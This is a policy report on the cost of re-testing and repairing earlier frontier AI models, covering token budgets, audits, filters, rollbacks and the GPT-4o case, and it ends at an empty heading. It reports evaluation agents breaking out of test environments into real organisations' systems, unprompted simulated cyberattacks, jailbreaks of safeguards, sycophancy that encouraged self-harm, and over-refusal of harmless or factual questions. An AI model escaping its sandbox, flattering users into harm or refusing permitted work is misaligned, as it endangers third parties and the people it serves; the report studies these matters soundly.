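# Who pays to evaluate and repair earlier frontier AI models

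## Why earlier models raise a question of cost

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as software agents that write code or operate a computer. Developers release new ones every few months, but they almost never delete the old ones, even after retiring them. Caswell reported in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (2026) that companies remove some models from their apps but keep them running behind the scenes. Other models remain on the drives of people who downloaded them. When there is a new test, a stricter standard or a newly found flaw, somebody may have to retest an older model and perhaps repair it. That work takes money, staff and computing time, and it is mostly unsettled who should provide them.

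*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra meets this definition today, but GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered in 2024, no longer does. This report uses "earlier model" to mean a frontier model that its developer had already released when a new evaluation duty, standard or finding appeared, whether or not the developer still offers it. GPT-4o is therefore an earlier model with respect to any standard from 2026, and even a week-old model becomes one as soon as someone finds a flaw in it.

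Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards, for example by counting how many steps of a simulated network break-in it can complete. An audit is broader, with an outside party checking a developer's systems, practices and safety claims against a standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, so an auditor might read internal records and interview staff to check whether a company ran the safety tests it describes in public.

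Remediation is any step that reduces the risk from a released model, from adding a filter to withdrawing the model completely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes one case. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could do this because GPT-4o is a closed model, which people can reach only through servers that OpenAI or a partner runs, so a change there reaches every user. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. People download them more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI cannot recall those copies, so fewer kinds of remediation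 are possible.

### Why a model may need testing again

A test at release measures a model together with the instructions, software tools and computing budget that the testers gave it. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". *Frontier Lag* (2026) recounts a finding by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, that better elicitation changed results on certain tasks much more than switching to another version of the model did.

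The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured how much of a model's capability a small computing budget alone can hide. The budget is counted in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes while it works. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses the "80% time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. On hacking tasks, one recent frontier model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. On another test, a simulated network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into, no model succeeded until AISI gave it at least 30 million tokens.

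Such jumps follow a rough pattern. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a little over four doublings. If the success rate is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound, and a later tester with more money may find the same model more capable than the first tester did. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The effect depends on the field. On a healthcare benchmark, AISI found that every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, and it expects extra computing to help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Repeating a hacking test is therefore more likely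 to change the estimate of a model's ability than repeating a test of medical advice.

Users can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour and capabilities in models that were relatively safe when released. Thousands of open-weight text models now in circulation were fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and a test of the original model at release does not cover these modified versions.

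Safeguards can fail without any change to the model. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it worked with the US government, AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to bypass the model's safeguards. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that opens up a wide range of forbidden uses. The Decoder reported that researchers at Amazon later bypassed the safeguards, and the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone and restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. The company suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, developers should expect safeguard failures after release and budget for them.

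Standards also rise. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, a list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand, and released results for four leading models already on the market. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI describes the standard as deliberately modest because it covers only publicly documented attacks that other developers already resist.

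More tests have followed. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic published a paper on 13 November arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. On 1 December Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals withstand common attacks. Comparing an earlier model with a current one on such a measure requires running it on both. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and the users' behaviour keep changing.

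An earlier model may also need more testing because its first evaluation was limited. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses what models know about biology, got four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. OpenAI had agreed to five. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time, and some of what it left out may have to wait until after release.

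### Whether earlier models are worth the money

A serious argument for leaving earlier models alone is that a model should be judged by its added risk, which is how much more harm people can do with it than with everything else available to them. An earlier model's added risk shrinks as newer models come out. AISI built a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. An attacker who can use Opus 4.6 gains little from GPT-4o. The older model also probably has less hidden ability left to find, since older models gained less from extra tokens in AISI's budget experiments.

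Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on the night of the suspension, the company said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the level of capability described in the critical report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the form of the argument is sound.

Old warnings can also look exaggerated in hindsight. In 2019, OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, then released it nine months later. In *What the world can learn from an 1851 locksmith*, Gostev, who works for the security company Kaspersky, writes that the feared harms did not follow and that the model now looks like a toy. But he is not reassured about current models, because Anthropic's Mythos produces working attacks on software, whereas GPT-2 wrote paragraphs.

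Evaluators are also scarce. A policy advocate told NPR that the field consists of an estimated few dozen organisations worldwide. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the abilities of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed substantial changes to the testing software, and some had been so far behind the frontier that a new figure would hardly have altered the trend. An evaluator who spends a month on GPT-4o has a month less for the next release, and the latest models have been more troubling. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, including a break-in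 at Hugging Face, involved models or versions of models that had never been available to the public, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains.

All this assumes that the newer model is a real substitute, which is true only if a would-be attacker can access it and get it to comply. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An older model that complies when the newest one refuses adds risk, however poorly it does on a leaderboard. FAR.AI's results make this plausible, because they show very large differences between models on sale at the same time. They do not show that safeguards weaken with age, and good data on this would help settle the dispute.

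A dangerous capability also remains dangerous after a better model comes out. In a short forum post, *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) warns that by 2035 anyone will easily get past the safeguards of a 2026 model, while its help with biological weapons would be as deadly as it is now. The post offers no measurements, and parts of it are openly guesswork.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. The best models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Later releases do not lower those scores. How long an earlier model stays dangerous probably depends on the field. An attack on a known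 software flaw stops working once defenders have patched the flaw, whereas a biological threat remains until medicine or the screening of DNA orders catches up.

The reply is strongest for open-weight copies. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual misusers, but developers cannot guarantee that people who already have a copy will install a fix, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a capability that worries evaluators in a closed model may soon be available for download. However, the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the risk from them lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That barrier is likely to fall as computing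 gets cheaper.

On balance, the evidence favours testing carefully chosen earlier models over testing all of them or none. A new weapons test on GPT-2 is unnecessary. It is much more worthwhile to test a model that came close to expert level in a dangerous field, especially if its weights are public.

### Costs, responsibility and shares

Once someone has decided that an earlier model needs work, asking who pays raises three questions. One is which costs arise, because rerunning a test, investigating an incident, adding a filter and withdrawing a model from sale have different costs.

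Another question is who is responsible for those costs. Candidates include the developer, a company that has since modified the model, the firm that hosts it and the person who used it. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, calls this a basic question that the debate over the July break-ins had left unanswered. He proposes strict liability, under which defendants pay for the harm an activity causes, however careful they were. The proposal covers compensation for harm, not the cost of re-testing a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

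Parties that share a bill still have to choose an allocation key, the quantity by which they divide it, such as revenue, training compute (the amount of calculation that went into making a model) or number of users. Suppose four developers have to test their earlier models against one new standard and hire a single evaluator to build the test. Each is plainly responsible for its own models, but they can still disagree about how to split the shared cost. A company with large revenue and few models would rather split it by number of models than by revenue, and a small company with many models would prefer the opposite.

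No law or published proposal appears to answer all three questions for AI, and those that answer part of them differ in legal force. The European Union's AI Act is binding and sets a deadline for models that were on the market before its duties began, but its provision on outside evaluators is only a recommendation to large developers, according to NPR. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. FAR.AI's minimum standard and AEF-1 come from private organisations and have no legal force. Porcaro's strict liability is a legal argument that a court would first have to accept. Fees and repair funds can be compulsory in other industries, but for AI developers they are only an analogy until a legislature decides otherwise.

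## What it costs to evaluate an earlier model

Evaluating an earlier model requires a set of tests, computing time, expert staff, secure access and a copy of the model that still runs. Many developers can share the costs that arise only once, but they can share little of the costs that recur with every model.

The cost of building a test is common to all the models tested, while the cost of running it is paid again for each one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a test of hacking ability costs $1 million to build and $100,000 to run on each model. Testing one model costs $1.1 million, but testing ten costs $2 million, or $200,000 each, and half of that total is the common cost. If the test instead cost $100,000 to build and $1 million to run on each model, the common cost for ten models would be about 1% of the total and hardly worth negotiating over.

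| Part of the cost | When it arises | Who has it in common |
|---|---|---|
| Building and maintaining a test suite | Once, with regular repairs and new questions | Every developer whose models take the test |
| Adapting the suite to a developer's software | Once per developer, sometimes again for a new type of model | One developer's models |
| Computing | Every time a model takes the test | Nobody |
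| Expert labour | Once to design the test, then again to interpret each model's results | All developers for the design, nobody for the interpretation |
| Secure access | Mostly when a developer and an evaluator first work together | One developer's models |
| Keeping an old model available | For as long as the model may need testing | Nobody |

### Building tests that several developers can use

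Part of the cost of building a test suite is checking that its tasks work. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the way the task requires. Every developer that runs such a benchmark pays for its agents to attempt impossible tasks. If developers paid jointly for one careful check, they would all save that expense.

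Test suites also become less reliable over time, because a developer that has seen the questions can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then no longer measures what it should. MLCommons, a consortium that runs the AILuminate safety test, keeps unused questions in reserve so that it can rotate them in, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Writing new questions is a recurring cost, but it is still a shared one.

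Developers who use the same supplier can also run into the same faults. Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, ran hacking tests for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and an OpenAI post quoted by Willison (2026) describe how some of Irregular's test environments had unintended internet access and models from both companies reached real systems. Anthropic concluded that evaluation environments increasingly need the same security as any other system in which its models run. This security makes a test suite more expensive to build, which increases the part of the cost that developers could share.

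### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already on sale. By the time they published the results on 27 August, OpenAI had also released GPT-5, so its four models had a successor.

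Both companies worked through a public API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some filters around its own models because those filters would have blocked the tests.

The tests found problems in both companies' models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as advice on planning terrorist attacks, and a simple, direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following system instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. The Claude models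 also refused to answer up to 70% of the questions on a test of factual accuracy.

The exercise also suggests how far one company's tests can be used on another's models. Anthropic used the same 250 opening scenarios for all six models in its main test, so it did not have to write new ones for OpenAI's. But it had built its software for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts, and Bowman and colleagues said their own set-up was almost certainly the cause. They left out o3-pro because their software did not support the API it needed. They also had to change one group of scenarios for o3 and o4-mini, so those scores were not directly comparable with the rest.

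For one test, OpenAI's staff found attacks that worked on OpenAI's models and then replayed them against Claude, which may have different weak points. Reusing a suite is much cheaper than building one, but the results are less reliable until somebody adapts the suite. An older model may need its own adaptation too, as some did when METR changed its task suite.

OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run overall and thought more standard software would make the next round easier. Bowman and colleagues, however, wrote that direct coordination takes "substantial logistical investment" and expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They saw more promise in publishing tests for anyone to run.

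Each company contributed its own researchers and tests. It is unclear whether either charged the other for API use, or how many hours their staff spent. Without that information, the exercise can't be used to estimate the cost of testing a rival's model.

The joint exercise also depended on goodwill, which may not last. On 1 August, after the tests but before the results were published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reports that Anthropic objected to OpenAI engineers using its coding tool, Claude Code, in breach of its terms of service. The dispute was not about the joint exercise, but a developer that relies on a competitor's API for safety tests has to plan for losing access.

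### Computing

The computing bill for a test is roughly the number of tasks, times the attempts at each task, times the tokens per attempt, times the price per token. Suppose a tester attempts each of 100 tasks five times, at $5 per million tokens. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the smaller of the budgets that AISI compared, the bill is $6,250. With 50 million, it is $125,000, and the larger token budget accounts for the entire twentyfold difference. Real bills also depend on current prices and on how many attempts end early. AISI's results showed that a tester who saves money by using a smaller token budget may miss part of what the model can do.

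Evaluating a model often requires running other models too. In the 2025 exercise, one Claude model played the user and another scored the conversations. Each misuse score was an average over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, or about 52,000 turns in total. The Claude model playing the user wrote half of those turns. Cheaper tokens for an old model would therefore reduce only part of the bill.

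The clearest dollar figure comes from an investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The investigators could not read all this themselves, so they had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 of API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

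OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR took no payment for the assessment. Both are standard METR policy. This avoids the conflict of interest that a fee would create, but the company under investigation still covers a large expense, which raises another conflict.

Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the investigation cost $400,000 in tokens. That is the right figure for the tokens, but OpenAI probably spent less on the computing, because the price of API credits normally includes a margin. However, the figure leaves out the investigators' salaries and the time of OpenAI's staff, nine of whom spoke to METR in some depth.

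The labour could have cost nearly as much as the credits. Three people working on site for six days is at most 18 person-days, or $90,000 at an assumed $5,000 per person per day. If all three worked full time from the first visit on 29 July to publication on 26 August, the total would be 63 person-days, or about $315,000. An itemised account would show the actual cost. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes such accounts for the cost of developing a model, and the same format would suit evaluations.

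An evaluator needs enough server capacity from the developer as well as money, and both limited METR's computing. OpenAI at first let the investigators use 40 million tokens per minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million. At the original limit, the heaviest analysis on the last visit could have taken ten times as long.

Free credits also tie the evaluator to the donor's models. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR then used the same model to analyse the evidence. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out. They caught ordinary mistakes, including one agent that overlooked a large amount of data, and they expect that others remain. They did not have time to check everything by hand.

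Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model, so the investigation was only partly about an earlier model. Investigating a released model would still require transcripts, computing and staff. The $400,000 figure is only one data point, and the cost of another investigation would depend on how much evidence there was and what questions it had to answer.

### Experts and secure access

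For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. He also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. If he is right, an audit takes a lot of staff time from both the auditor and the developer. Access to people may be harder to arrange for an earlier model, because those who built it may have moved to other projects or left.

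Much of a full audit covers the company as a whole rather than any particular model. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, they want auditors to look at company-wide risks. A company's information security and the way it makes safety decisions affect all of its models, so adding an earlier model to an audit already under way should cost much less than auditing it separately. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so any price for them would be a guess.

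Giving outside testers secure access adds to the cost, because they often need more than the public version of a model. OpenAI has given some testers early versions and versions with fewer safeguards, and has agreed where necessary not to keep the testers' data. Company staff have to prepare and protect each version.

Evaluators and developers also have a conflict over what each must disclose. Google DeepMind (2026) explains that usually either the evaluator has had to show the developer its questions or the developer has had to hand over its weights. If the evaluator shares its questions, a suite that was expensive to write may be less useful for later models.

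In August 2026, Google and its partners announced that they had tested a way around this on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model from 2025. The evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Google put the model's weights and the evaluators put their questions in an enclave, a protected part of a server that runs only code both sides have approved. OpenMined, which supplied the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither side could see the other's material.

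The encryption added under 5% to the computing required, according to MINT Research's summary of the pilot's technical report, a figure based on Nvidia's measurements of the chip. The main expense was staff time for legal agreements and code review. The two sides could probably reuse much of an agreement for the next model, but they would have to review any new code.

The pilot also fell short of its design. Rebuilding the model entirely from open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. The model was small enough to run on a single chip, and the method's developers have not yet shown that it works on the clusters that larger models need. AVERI took no payment, so the pilot provides little evidence about the market price of an audit.

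Evaluators also have to pay for security, and the more credits and confidential material they hold, the more they have to spend. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to its API account and used up a substantial amount of credits.

### Old models and old records

An old model is cheap to store but expensive to keep ready for use. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard drive. To answer requests, it has to be loaded into the memory of AI chips. The chip used in the Gemini pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size would need at least 13 of them just to hold its parameters. A developer can avoid most of this cost by storing the model and restarting it only for tests, as long as the developer also keeps the software and someone who knows how to run the model. Anyone can keep a copy of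 an open-weight model, and whoever tests it pays for the chips.

Keeping a dangerous model available for testing means paying to guard it, and developers sometimes make a model unavailable for safety reasons. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and barred its own researchers from using it. METR could therefore read what the agents had done but could not test how the model would behave in a slightly different situation. The Decoder reports that METR had said a thorough inquiry requires being able to rerun the models.

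Some tests require more than the finished model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to examine the intermediate versions that a developer saves during training. MINT Research reports that Apollo expects this to be affordable because it can be done while training continues. An earlier model has already been trained, so evaluators can examine only what the developer kept. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This requires at least partly retraining the model, which could easily cost more than all the other tests combined.

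Old records are often a cheaper source of evidence. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own past hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

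Anthropic did not state how many people or how much computing the review took. It stopped all its hacking tests on the first day, so the review also delayed other work. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

METR searched its own past evaluations too. By the end of August, an initial scan had found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside the tests.

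Anthropic covered over 100 times as many runs in a day or so as METR's investigators covered in six days at OpenAI. This is mostly because Anthropic was looking for one kind of event, whereas METR wanted to know why the agents acted as they did, how they worked together and whether they hid anything. A developer can afford to scan the records of many old models and keep the expensive analysis for the few cases that need it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that Anthropic is now analysing its own incidents in depth, along with one that AISI had reported, and plans an independent review with METR.

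A search of old records works even if the model is offline, but it covers only what the model did in the original tests. It also depends on how good the records are. OpenAI's transcripts did not show when each action took place, and the company told METR that it could not reconstruct the times with the staff hours and computing available. The investigators had to estimate the times themselves and check their method against 20 exact ones. Recording the time of each action during the original tests would have cost almost nothing.

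## What can be repaired in a released model, and at what cost

When a test or a search of old records turns up a fault, the options for repair depend mostly on whether the developer still controls the model. *Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives an early list of remedies for closed models, based on how security teams respond to computer break-ins. The remedies range from blocking individual users to shutting the model down, with limits in between on how often people can use the model, which features it has and what they may use it for. The paper's examples are invented, but developers have since tried many of these remedies on real models, and a few of the costs are now public.

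### Remedies for a closed model

A developer that still runs the model has roughly six options, from a few changed sentences to full withdrawal.

| Remedy | What it can fix | Who can apply it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Tone and simple habits | The developer, or a business for its own product | Little money, but possible side effects on other answers |
| Input and output filters | Requests and answers in a defined dangerous field | The developer, the host, or a business for its own product | Computing, and refusals of harmless requests |
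| Account restrictions | Misuse by, or harm to, a group that can be identified | Whoever manages the accounts | Lost users and identity checks |
| Further training | Behaviour built into the model | The developer | Staff, computing and a new round of tests |
| Rollback | A fault that a recent update introduced | The developer | The update's improvements |
| Withdrawal | Any fault, wherever access ends | The developer or the host | Lost revenue, and disruption for customers |

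The mildest remedy is to change the system prompt, the text a developer puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. This needs no training and can go live within hours. But the underlying model stays the same, so a user who gets around the prompt will see the old behaviour again. A business that uses the model through an API normally writes its own system prompt. It can therefore make this repair for its own customers, and it must do so itself because an edit to ChatGPT's prompt does not affect its product.

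Filters outside the model block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic's filters, called constitutional classifiers, are AI models that it trains from a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations.

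A year later, Anthropic described a system that needs much less computing. Its engineers had first built a filter that reads each question together with its answer. This more than halved the number of successful attacks but took 50% more computing. They then added an initial check, called a probe, which reuses calculations the model has already done and passes only suspicious exchanges to the filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold reduction in computing compared with running the filter on every exchange. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the computing for Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025. In a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

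For a model that costs $10 million a year to run, the filter bill would fall from $2.37 million to about $100,000. At that price, a developer can hardly call filtering an earlier model unaffordable. But Anthropic measured these figures on its own models, and they exclude the cost of the staff who build and test the system. Its testers spent 1,700 hours attacking the new filters without finding a universal jailbreak, but thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5 missed a bypass that Amazon's researchers later found. A probe also has to fit one model's internal workings, so a developer with ten old models probably needs ten probes.

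Account restrictions change who can use a model without changing the model itself. In autumn 2025, Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, stopped under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. Several families had sued over the suicides and mental health problems of teenagers who used the service (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Character.AI may have lost many users because of the ban, since nearly a third of US teenagers say they use chatbots daily.

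A restriction like this works only if the developer can identify the users it covers. OpenAI now estimates which ChatGPT users are under 18, and a wrong estimate either limits an adult or leaves a teenager unprotected. A developer that cannot reliably identify the restricted group may end up withdrawing the model from everyone, as Anthropic did when it could not verify the nationality of Fable 5's users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest preparing the opposite arrangement, a list of approved customers, such as emergency services, who keep their access when everyone else loses it. They warn that a developer can identify its paying customers more easily than the people who use products built on its model.

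Further training changes the model itself, so the repair carries over to every product that uses the new version. But it often hides a dangerous ability instead of removing it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the usual method, training on human ratings of answers, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying knowledge. The new version also needs testing, because training that fixes one fault can introduce another. No developer seems to have published the cost of retraining an earlier model, and under European Commission guidance, some developers don't have to do this retraining.

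Rollback is quicker if the developer has kept an older version without the fault. It works for a bad update but not for a flaw that has been there since release.

Withdrawal is the surest remedy, and its cost depends heavily on the model's age. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), says developers recoup a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. The suspension of Fable 5 came in that period. Withdrawing an old model may even save the developer money. According to Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it can withdraw a model without destroying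 it.

By contrast, customers' costs rise the longer a model is available, because they build more on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues noted that hardly anyone depended on either by then, and expected companies to become more reluctant to withdraw models once many other products relied on them.

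### GPT-4o

OpenAI has tried most of these remedies on GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline for the faulty update, which the company finished rolling out on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. They changed the system prompt late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

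OpenAI published no figure for the direct cost of reversing the update, but it was probably small: a weekend's work for some staff and a day of careful switching. The reversal also undid whatever the update had improved. Extra testing will probably cost more over time. OpenAI's release checks had not included a test for sycophancy, and a small trial group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It has since added sycophancy tests and decided that behaviour problems can block a launch, which makes every later release a little more expensive.

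The rollback also restored a version that some plaintiffs consider dangerous. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025, two months after the rollback. Her mother alleges that she expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times since January 2024 and that OpenAI's safety systems never intervened. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his family alleges that the chatbot fed his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case brought by Soelberg's estate because it overlapped with a state case about his mother's death. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge refused in April 2026. The ruling allows both cases to continue but does not decide whether ChatGPT caused the deaths. If the plaintiffs are right about the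 cause, GPT-4o had problems beyond one bad update, and a rollback could not have fixed them.

The number of cases has grown quickly. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reported at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding by June 2026, when Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Some plaintiffs claim that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before a Google event. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight more state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs sued in one week of October. Many of the states' claims resemble those they had recently settled with Meta, so not all of these suits should be attributed to one model.

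Legal costs could become OpenAI's largest expense from GPT-4o, but it is too early to estimate them. Character.AI and Google settled five similar cases in January 2026, and the terms were not immediately available.

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users objected so strongly that it soon brought the model back for paying subscribers. In Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user describes how GPT-4o helped them through anxiety and depression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than to earlier kinds of technology. The company also promised paying users more access to GPT-5's reasoning mode, so the backlash added to its computing costs.

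GPT-4o's final withdrawal from ChatGPT came on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered much of what people had liked about it. The share was small partly because free users could no longer choose GPT-4o. With 500 million users, 0.1% would still be half a million people. They lost a tool they preferred, and some lost what they regarded as a companion. The withdrawal may have benefited people whom GPT-4o was harming.

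OpenAI presented GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT as a product decision, not a safety repair, and kept the model available through the API, so businesses could still offer it to their own users. Businesses that used it inside ChatGPT had to adapt. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period, now for other older models, in which customers can rework their procedures and update their custom chatbots. Developers who used one API version, chatgpt-4o-latest, had until 17 February to switch, according to Context Studios' *Farewell, GPT-4o*.

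OpenAI paid for the prompt change, the rollback and the new tests, and it is paying to defend the lawsuits. Businesses paid for their own migration. Users suffered whatever harm the model did, and many also lost the model. Only the harm is likely to lead to compensation, and only if the courts order it or OpenAI settles.

### What remains for an open-weight model

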